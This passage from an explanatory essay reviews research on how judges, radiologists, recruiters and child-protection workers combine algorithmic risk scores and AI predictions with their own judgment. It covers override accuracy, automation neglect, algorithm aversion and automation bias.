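| People alone | 0.756 | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the prediction | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw it | not tested | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In every column, people did better when they saw the algorithm's prediction, but still did worse than the algorithm. In the first experiment, 24% of those who saw the prediction outscored the algorithm on the 25 cases they judged, and 64% scored lower.

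In the larger bail experiment, 32.3% of the defendants broke the terms of release. Someone who answered 30% for every defendant without reading a profile would have scored about 0.781, more than the average participant scored with the algorithm's help. For loans, where 26% of borrowers defaulted, the same answer would have scored about 0.806, slightly more than people who simply saw the prediction scored. The algorithm beat this constant answer by only about 0.02. These outcomes are hard to predict, and people lost points by reading too much into the details of a profile.

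Green and Chen measured how far the algorithm moved participants' predictions, on a scale where 0 means that they matched what others had predicted without help and 1 means that they adopted the algorithm's figure. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the algorithm more weight than their own judgment, but apparently still too little. Performance averaged 0.81 among the ten participants who said they had followed the algorithm completely, 0.79 among those who mixed its output with their own judgment, and 0.77 among the nine who said they had ignored it. The groups at the extremes are tiny and participants chose their own strategy, so this is only suggestive.

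Nobody found a strategy that beat the algorithm, which is also unsurprising, because race and gender were the only facts the participants had about a defendant that the algorithm had not already used. A judge who hears a defendant's lawyer knows more. The experiments show how laypeople handle a score when they have almost no information beyond what the algorithm uses, which is a hard test of human review.

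### Judging one's own accuracy

A reviewer who is no more accurate than the algorithm overall could still help if she knew when to defer to it, but the participants did not know when to do so. In the first bail experiment, people who expressed more confidence in their predictions did somewhat worse. Participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy had no significant relation to how well it had performed on the cases they saw.

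These participants had to judge accuracy without learning what the defendants went on to do, much as most recruiters never learn what became of the people they rejected. In the larger experiments, Green and Chen also told one group the true outcome after every case, but this didn't help the group judge its own accuracy or the algorithm's. Its predictions were less accurate than those of people who saw the algorithm's prediction without feedback. After the first case, many in the group switched to predicting 0% or 100%, apparently because the feedback was always yes or no. A defendant with a 30% risk will usually comply, but that doesn't mean the right prediction was 0%.

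In their larger experiments, Green and Chen also tested whether people relied more on the algorithm when its predictions were better. They tested five ways of presenting the prediction, each for both bail and loan decisions. People relied more on better predictions in one of the ten comparisons and more on worse predictions in three. The other six showed no significant relation.

### Differences by race

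The algorithm didn't use race, but people responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. In the first experiment, when the algorithm's prediction was lower than people's unaided predictions, its influence was about the same for Black and white defendants. When its prediction was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also predicted a higher figure than the algorithm in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

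In the larger bail experiment, the gap was wider, with upward influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Among people who had made their own prediction first, the gap was only 0.07.

Green and Chen found that part of the difference in influence was a direct response to race. But race had no significant effect on how people departed from the algorithm's figure once the analysis accounted for other facts. People raised their predictions for defendants who had more prior arrests, more prior convictions or a missed court date, all of which were more common among Black defendants in these records. The algorithm had already included those facts, so the participants were counting them twice.

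### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Radiologists made a similar mistake in a much more realistic experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some cases with only the image, and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions or both. The AI, trained on 224,316 X-rays, estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone, so the clinical history, when shown, was information that only the radiologists had.

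Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating patients with a condition from those without. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained some information that the AI's did not.

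When radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%. Yet they became no more accurate on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure without them and harmed those who had already been confident that the patient didn't have the condition. Someone who combines evidence correctly should not expect an additional prediction to make their judgments worse, though it may not improve them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked how the radiologists were combining the AI's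 predictions with their own judgment.

They work with *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Slightly simplified, their model is

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds. A radiologist who combines correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts as evidence from the AI only the information it adds to what she has already seen.

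The radiologists departed from this in two ways. Their b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. They also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this *signal dependence neglect*, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls it "correlation neglect".

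Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain the harm. A radiologist who makes only this mistake moves in the right direction but stops too soon, so whenever the AI changes her decision, the new decision is better. Treating the AI's reading as independent of her own is more dangerous. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist examines a faint shadow, decides it is harmless and puts the chance of the condition at 10%. The AI says 40%. Going from the 20% base rate to 40% multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If she multiplies her own odds of 1 to 9 by the same number, she gets 23%. But if the AI's figure rests entirely on the shadow she has already examined, it adds nothing and she should stay at 10%.

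In this example, the two mistakes partly offset each other. With a b of one half, the radiologist would arrive at about 15% instead of 23%. Training her only to trust the AI more would make this error worse.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight (automation neglect). Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in work related to fact-checking, attribute this more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI. If so, telling reviewers how accurate the software is would address the smaller part of the problem. The radiologists had already seen figures on the AI's performance and 50 worked examples, and only 16% of them thought the AI was inaccurate.

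The radiology result calls for caution for two reasons. Accuracy was measured against the opinions of specialists who read the X-rays together with clinical histories, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge made the test harder for the AI. They got similar results with several other standards, but these also relied on human opinion. The main analysis also covers only two broad types of finding. It is harder to blame the result on a lack of skill or effort, because the radiologists were about as accurate as the hospital staff who had originally read the same images, and paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

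### The same weight for every case

The radiologists' b is an average over many cases. A reviewer with private information also needs to vary the weight by case, relying more on her own judgment when she knows something important that the software lacks and less when she doesn't.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) finds that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information. The paper's term for this is *naïve advice weighting*. As a result, people follow the algorithm too closely when they have such information and not closely enough when they don't.

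An invented example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. A recruiter and her software each predict the later performance ratings of 100 applicants. She knows a decisive fact about five of them and predicts their ratings exactly, while the software is off by two points on each. The software predicts the other 95 ratings exactly, while she is off by 1.5 points on each.

| How she combines the two predictions | Mean squared error |
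|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0.20 |
| Gives her own prediction half the weight every time | 0.58 |
| Gives her own prediction 9% of the weight every time | 0.18 |
| Follows herself on the five and the software on the rest | 0 |

Giving her judgment half the weight nearly triples the error, even though she has the kind of information the employer hoped for. The best constant weight, about 9%, does little better than ignoring her. Her knowledge is valuable only if she leaves the software's output unchanged in the 95 cases where she has nothing to add.

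The large average gain in the meta-analysis could arise even if people never recognised the algorithm's errors. Someone less accurate than the algorithm will usually improve by averaging her judgment with its prediction, even if she gives the prediction the same weight in every case. An employer whose recruiters improve after it buys software therefore can't infer that they are catching the software's mistakes.

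### Radiologists using AI at work

Experiments last hours or weeks, but people might get better at combining an algorithm's output with their own judgment over years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. They rejected 30% of its flags at first and 12% by the second year.

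If the radiologists had been dismissing flags on real clots and began accepting them, they had learned something, and their h and f both improved. If they had only become more willing to agree, they would also have accepted more false alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured agreement with the software, so their results fit either explanation. Patients' death rate didn't change, but it is an imprecise measure of how well radiologists read scans.

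Some radiologists rejected about half of the software's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they differ greatly in skill or see very different patients, some of them must be giving the software too much or too little weight.

### Taking the combining away from the reviewer

If people know useful things but combine them badly, an institution could collect their judgments and combine them mechanically, with a formula. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) tested a formula that weights each judgment by how confident the person or machine is. Combining people's judgments with those of one or more machines this way consistently improved performance in classifying images and forecasting neuroscience results. The theorem of Peng and colleagues implies that an employer would need its own records to know whether this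 works for its applicants.

The alternative is to divide the cases between the AI and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, the value of a correct diagnosis and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist who does see it, though many more would if radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologist. Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a 2025 press release from RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published their editorial.

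Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky arrive at a slightly different policy, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest with its prediction in front of them. But nearly all of the benefit comes from dividing the cases, and showing people the prediction adds a negligible amount.

Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and to the AI in advance. The pooled effect was 0.22 when people and AI together were compared with whichever did better alone. The interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

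## Overrides by judges, hiring managers and child-protection workers

Most of the evidence comes from experiments, in which people lose little by departing from an algorithm's advice. Judges, hiring managers and child-protection workers override algorithms in cases that matter, often using information that no experimenter gave them. Researchers have a harder time establishing whether these overrides help, because they must rely on court or personnel records that lack many outcomes. The most careful attempt concerns bail, where the law defines a right decision and the courts record what defendants do after release.

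### How to grade a judge's overrides

The study by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report that scored the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. A points system produced the scores from facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. The algorithm recommended detention if the score for a new arrest was 6. Otherwise it recommended release, often with regular check-ins.

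The judges could ignore this advice for any reason. They overrode it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charges and the notes of a pretrial officer. The researchers could therefore read most of the judges' private information in this court, because it was on paper.

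To grade the overrides, the researchers had to estimate how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) would have occurred if the algorithm had decided alone. The records don't show this because of the selective labels problem. Without any assumptions about the people the judges kept in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The court's rota offers a way round the problem. The court sits day and night, and about 60 judges take turns, so which judge a defendant gets depends almost entirely on when the police made the arrest. Among people arrested at similar times, different judges therefore get similar defendants on average. If more of one judge's released defendants get into trouble, the difference is probably due to the judge.

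The first of the method's three steps is to estimate what share of the defendants scoring at or below a cutoff would misbehave if all of them were released. If one judge released them all, the rate could be measured directly, and because of the rota it would also apply to her colleagues' defendants. Where no judge released them all, many released nearly all. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, fitted a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

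The second step repeats this for a series of cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used. The third step compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, she is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. Since both release the same share, a higher misconduct rate for the judge means that she chose the wrong people to release.

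### What the overrides did

At the judges' own release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the average rate. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. They also found that 69% did worse than a lottery releasing the same share of defendants at random, even though the judges saw the algorithm's advice and followed it in most cases.

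These estimates come from the 2023 working paper, and some are less precise than others. The 90% has a standard error of about 6 points and the 69% has one of 14, so the share of judges who did worse than a lottery could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 97%. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the abstract, they again reported that 90% of judges underperformed, that most overrides were no better than random and that 10% of judges did better, but they did not give the 2.4-point figure or the exact 69%.

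A rough calculation from the working paper's figures suggests that the defendants the judges detained were less risky than those they released. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and 15.9% of those, or about 13 people, went on to misbehave. Had the judges released all 100, about 14.7 would have done so. The 17 people they detained would have added only 1.5 cases of misconduct, a rate of about 9%. That figure is uncertain because it depends on the extrapolated rate for the whole population. If that rate were two percentage points higher, the detained group's rate would be about 21%. Even 21% would be only a modest success, because the judges were supposed to be detaining the riskiest sixth of defendants.

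Angelova and colleagues got much the same result when they counted only arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. This suggests that the judges didn't do worse simply because they cared more about, say, violence than missed hearings. In every group of defendants examined, whether divided by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike than the algorithm would have done, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the poor results of the others.

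A critic could also question the extrapolation. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge had gone and made assumptions that favored the judges about everyone else. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

Luck explained only part of the differences between judges. A judge who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

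To find out what good judges do, Angelova and colleagues divided judges into two groups. They counted a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Even by this generous standard, the high-skill group reduced misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the rest increased it by 3.5.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. They were no more experienced and did not differ in sex, race, party or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with eight characteristics tested on 62 judges, this one difference could be a coincidence.

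Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. The researchers built a model of each group that predicted its release decisions from those inputs, much like the "model of the judge" in the older research on experts. If they had followed these models, both groups would have done slightly worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than their own model, as experts usually do. The better judges outperformed theirs because their departures from it improved their decisions, a benefit that Kuncel and colleagues estimated at about zero for experts in general.

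This insight must have come from private information, and the reports suggest how the judges used it. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with a violent crime against an adult or had an aggravating factor noted by the pretrial officer, although both predict misconduct. These habits explain only a small part of the damage, since a model that included the private information in the reports accounted for about 1 of the 3.5 points. The rest came from decisions in which the model could find no pattern.

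The weaker judges also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. To set bail, a judge has to guess what the defendant can pay, because the report has no information about the defendant's finances. A wrong guess can keep a low-risk defendant in jail for lack of money or let a riskier one buy release. The better judges more often ordered supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with the victim.

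These conditions complicate the claim that the better judges were better at prediction. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she releases the same people as other judges. She would still be adding something the algorithm doesn't, but through the conditions she sets rather than more accurate predictions.

The third difference concerns vivid events. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a person arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while already on release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge made the earlier release decision. But over the next four shifts, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points before returning to normal. They fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by close to zero for white ones. Misconduct among those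 released didn't detectably fall, so the judges had not become more discerning.

The weaker judges accounted for this reaction. Their release rates fell by 5.6 points, while those of the better judges hardly changed. The estimated gap between the groups is slightly too imprecise to rule out chance, but it is consistent with a survey of the judges. Among the 28 who answered, the weaker judges reported giving more weight to race when setting bail, and the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money. Angelova and colleagues describe all the evidence on how judges reached their decisions as suggestive.

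They also cite two studies of doctors. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from the treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. As with the judges, a high rate of departures can reflect either expertise or a lack of it.

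### Why the Dane County trial came out differently

The trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues in Dane County used 1,891 first arrests and a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, which a formula turns into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. Seeing the score did not make the judge more accurate, but the judge did better than the score alone would have, chiefly because following the score would have led to more needless cash bail. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often.

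Random assignment made it simple to compare decisions made with and without the score. Comparing the judge with the score alone was harder, because no defendant's case was decided on the score alone. From the recorded outcomes, the researchers could calculate only the best and worst that the score might have performed. They found that a large language model, too, would have done worse than the judge. They used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

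The results differ from those in the mid-Atlantic city partly because the two places used different algorithms. The city had developed its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The researchers also asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm so that it releases as many people as the judge does. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the recommendations without adjusting them, and these tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions when the two differed.

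An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released without bail.

| Who decides | Cash bail imposed | Imposed needlessly | Offenders released without bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Score, at the judge's rate | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Score, at its own cutoff | 40 | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The score is better than the judge at telling risky defendants from safe ones, as the second row shows, so it does better than she does at a fixed release rate. Its recommendations are nevertheless worse than her decisions, because the cutoff was set too low. For a county that might let the recommendations take effect unreviewed, the relevant comparison is between those recommendations and her decisions. However, if the judge does better only because the cutoff is too harsh, the county could also raise the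 cutoff.

The Dane County results don't show how the score would have performed at the judge's own rate, so it's unclear how much of the contrast the cutoff explains. This problem hardly arose in the mid-Atlantic city, because the algorithm recommended releasing 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%. Differences between judges may also explain some of the contrast, since one in ten of the city's judges beat the algorithm and other courts may have more who do.

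### Sentences that serve more than one purpose

Bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges who pass sentence may also consider how much blame a person deserves, so they can override a risk score without disagreeing with it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges see a score for the risk of reoffending. Judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

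Part of the explanation is that the judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the most important inputs to the score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. These overrides are errors if the only aim is to prevent crime, but a judge may agree with the forecast and still pass a shorter sentence because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges mispredict, because the studies mistook disagreements about the aims of sentencing for disagreements about risk.

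This explanation is weaker for the mid-Atlantic city, where the law ruled out such aims, though a judge may have them anyway. It may help explain why risk scores often change decisions so little. A research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) concludes that AI aids have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Bail is a partial exception. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in marginal cases.

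### Managers who hire against the test

The main study of overrides in hiring is *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li. They followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test sorted applicants by how promising they looked, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers measured how long recruits stayed, which matters in these jobs because many people soon leave and the firm has to train replacements.

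After the firms brought in the test, new recruits stayed about 15% longer. Hoffman, Kahn and Li then compared managers who had similar pools of applicants but differed in how often they passed over a better-scoring applicant for a worse-scoring one. Managers who did this more often hired recruits who left sooner. If those managers had been acting on good private information, their recruits should have stayed at least as long as other managers' recruits. The 15% is the gain from introducing the test while managers could still override it, so it doesn't measure the harm done by the overrides.

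In the bail study, by contrast, judges who overrode more often did no worse than those who overrode less. The two results are compatible, because people who override more will do more harm if nearly everyone's overrides are harmful, but not necessarily if some people override well and others badly. An employer therefore can't safely identify poor reviewers by counting their overrides, even though the count seems to have been informative in these 15 firms.

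How long a recruit stays is only one measure of a good hire, and a firm may also want its recruiters to treat men and women fairly. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of suggested candidates, which they may use or ignore. The screen hides each candidate's name, photograph, date of birth and gender.

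The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. It measures fairness by comparing the rates at which women and men with similar qualifications are selected:

ratio = share of women selected / share of men selected

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The lists that recruiters compiled alone were fairer than the system's, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the system's suggestions first and then searched for more people. The combination did better than either alone, which the experiments on accuracy showed is uncommon.

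The recruiters, however, chose when to look at the suggestions, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so some of the difference may come from the vacancies. Jobindex also doesn't know which candidates got the job or how well they did it. The study doesn't measure whether a recruiter who makes a list fairer also makes it better or worse in other respects.

### Child-protection workers and the score that went wrong

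In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child-abuse hotline decide which reports the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment, because they could compare the score a worker saw with the one she should have seen.

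The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In the notation used earlier, their *h* was higher than their *f*, which a lottery would not achieve. This is direct evidence that people at work can notice a faulty output. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so a score that badly misrepresented the records might well have looked odd to them.

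A score counted as wrong here only if it differed from what the algorithm should have calculated, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor forecast for a particular child. The workers may have been good at spotting miscalculated scores but no better than the bail judges at spotting correctly calculated scores that were poor forecasts. The study therefore supports keeping a person in place to catch malfunctions, but it doesn't establish that the workers' overrides of correctly calculated scores made the county's decisions more accurate.

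In a later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton, Anna Kawakami and colleagues examined four years of decisions and interviewed the workers. If the county had simply followed the algorithm, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases it investigated would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the score could not take into account.

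The child-protection workers' overrides made outcomes more equal between Black and white children, but that alone doesn't show that they made decisions more accurate. Suppose an algorithm recommends investigating 70% of reports about Black children and 50% of those about white children. If workers reversed 27.5% of its recommendations at random, the county would investigate 59% of the first group and still 50% of the second. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 9, as it did in Allegheny County, even though the reversals had nothing to do with the facts of any case. Interviews with the workers suggest that they didn't override at random. But a narrower gap can come from better judgment, noise or a deliberate decision to treat groups more equally, and each affects the children differently.

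Cheng and colleagues report more mixed results on accuracy, which is hard to define here. The agency can rarely remove a child without investigating first, so the decision to investigate partly creates the outcome that the score predicts. Removal is also the same agency's decision, not a direct record of harm. If the county has investigated Black families too readily, a worker who departs from the score could make a better decision while making the score look less accurate.

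### Why poor overrides persist

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, offers a reason why people keep overriding an algorithm that is usually right. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who had made the same mistake.

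This puts a good algorithm at a disadvantage with people who work with it. Software that is right 80% of the time makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 applications, and a recruiter who uses it daily will remember some absurd ones. If she is right 65% of the time, she makes 350 mistakes, but each seemed reasonable to her at the time. Recruiters may also start out with less trust in software. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations more when they came from a human expert than from an AI.

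Algorithm aversion explains why people override too often, but not why they override the wrong cases. The bail judges evidently paid attention to their algorithm, because release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points between neighbouring scores where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The better judges overrode it just as often as the weaker ones. If the weaker judges had only disliked the algorithm, their overrides should have been frequent but no worse than random. Instead, they reacted to the wrong facts, a habit they could have unlearned if they had seen the results.

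Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan argue that reviewers often can't see enough results to learn from. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023), they model a person who supervises a machine over many decisions and revises her opinion of it as she goes. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to take a tissue sample. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she takes the sample. Because each case is serious, she does what seems best for each patient and won't take a sample merely to test the machine.

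In this model, the doctor may never settle on either ignoring the machine or accepting it, and may instead keep overruling it from time to time, even though she draws correct conclusions from everything she sees. She may also end up believing that the machine is better when it is not. These problems arise because she lacks data, and her own decisions determine which data she gets. They do not depend on pride, laziness or dislike of computers, so training people to be more open-minded would not solve them.

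The selective labels problem affects the reviewer here as well as the researcher. Suppose a recruiter turns away 30 applicants the software recommended and hires 30 it recommended rejecting, and two-thirds of the overrides of each kind are mistakes. She sees 20 of the 30 people she hired fail, which might make her doubt her judgment. But she never learns that 20 of the applicants she turned away would have succeeded, so she sees only half of her mistakes.

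The figures from the bail study suggest a similar proportion. Judges detained 12% of the 84% of defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of the remaining 16%. Slightly more than half of their overrides were therefore decisions to detain, which can never be visibly wrong. Even when a released defendant got into trouble, the case usually came before a different judge. Judges therefore saw few of the consequences of their own decisions, but they did see other people's worst failures, and the weaker judges reacted to those.

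The missing feedback also makes overrides harsher than they should be. Newspapers may report it when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody reports on the detained man who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to detain in doubtful cases, whatever she thinks of the algorithm. Public pressure seems to change judges' decisions without improving them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of competitive partisan elections, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

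## Automation bias and why reviewers let errors pass

The judges and managers whose overrides did harm were reversing sound recommendations, but a reviewer can also fail by accepting a wrong one. If the recruiter's software is wrong about 200 of 1,000 applicants and she corrects 80 of the mistakes, she approves the other 120. For some of those applicants she had no evidence of a mistake, but for others she had the evidence and accepted the software's recommendation anyway. Psychologists call the second kind of failure *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary.

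### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, following a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output. For example, the software misreads the dates on a CV and recommends rejection, and the recruiter rejects the applicant even though she has the CV open. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system raised no alert. For example, a recruiter who relies on software to flag false certificates, and no longer checks them herself, will miss any that the software misses.

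The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where computers took over much of the work of watching instruments. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote in 1996 that pilots might use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", meaning a shortcut that spares them from checking the instruments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually but not always correct. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97%. Those with the aid also followed recommendations that the gauges plainly contradicted.

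In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) connected these results with research on operators who monitor an automated process while doing other work. They explained both sets of findings by how people direct their attention. An operator with several tasks attends to the ones that seem to need it, so she tends to check a reliable machine less. She may also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. Both experts and beginners made these errors.

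Most later experiments test commission errors, because it is easy to plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it. Omission errors may matter just as much when software selects the cases a person reviews, as in a benefits office that investigates only the claims its system flags.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

People can agree with an algorithm because both rely on the same evidence, so the rate of agreement alone doesn't measure automation bias. Suppose a recruiter is right about 65% of applicants on her own, the software is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 59% of applicants even if she never sees its output, because both will be right about 52% and both wrong about 7%.

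If the recruiter agrees with the software more often when she sees its output, that may be an improvement. In the table, the software is 80% accurate. The recruiter who sees its recommendations reverses 40% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones, as in the earlier example.

| In 1,000 applications | Recruiter without the recommendation | Recruiter with it |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the software when it is wrong | 130 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
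| Differs from the software when it is right | 280 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| Correct decisions | 650 | 760 |

The recruiter makes 110 more correct decisions with the software's recommendations than without them. They help her avoid 160 mistakes but lead her to make 50 that she would not have made on her own.

Those 50 mistakes may not all be due to bias. If she can't tell which recommendations are wrong, it is sensible to follow software that is more accurate than she is, even though she will accept some errors as a result. A convincing test of automation bias needs outputs known to be wrong, evidence that would have revealed the error, and some way of knowing what the person would have decided without the output.

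Reviewers can agree with an algorithm without being influenced by it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. To test whether the scores affected decisions, the researchers built two models of similar accuracy and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average. About 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, and showing the higher score raised that by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The models had learned from the university's past decisions, so they tended to favour the applicants whom the officers would have favoured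 anyway.

### The effort of checking and correcting

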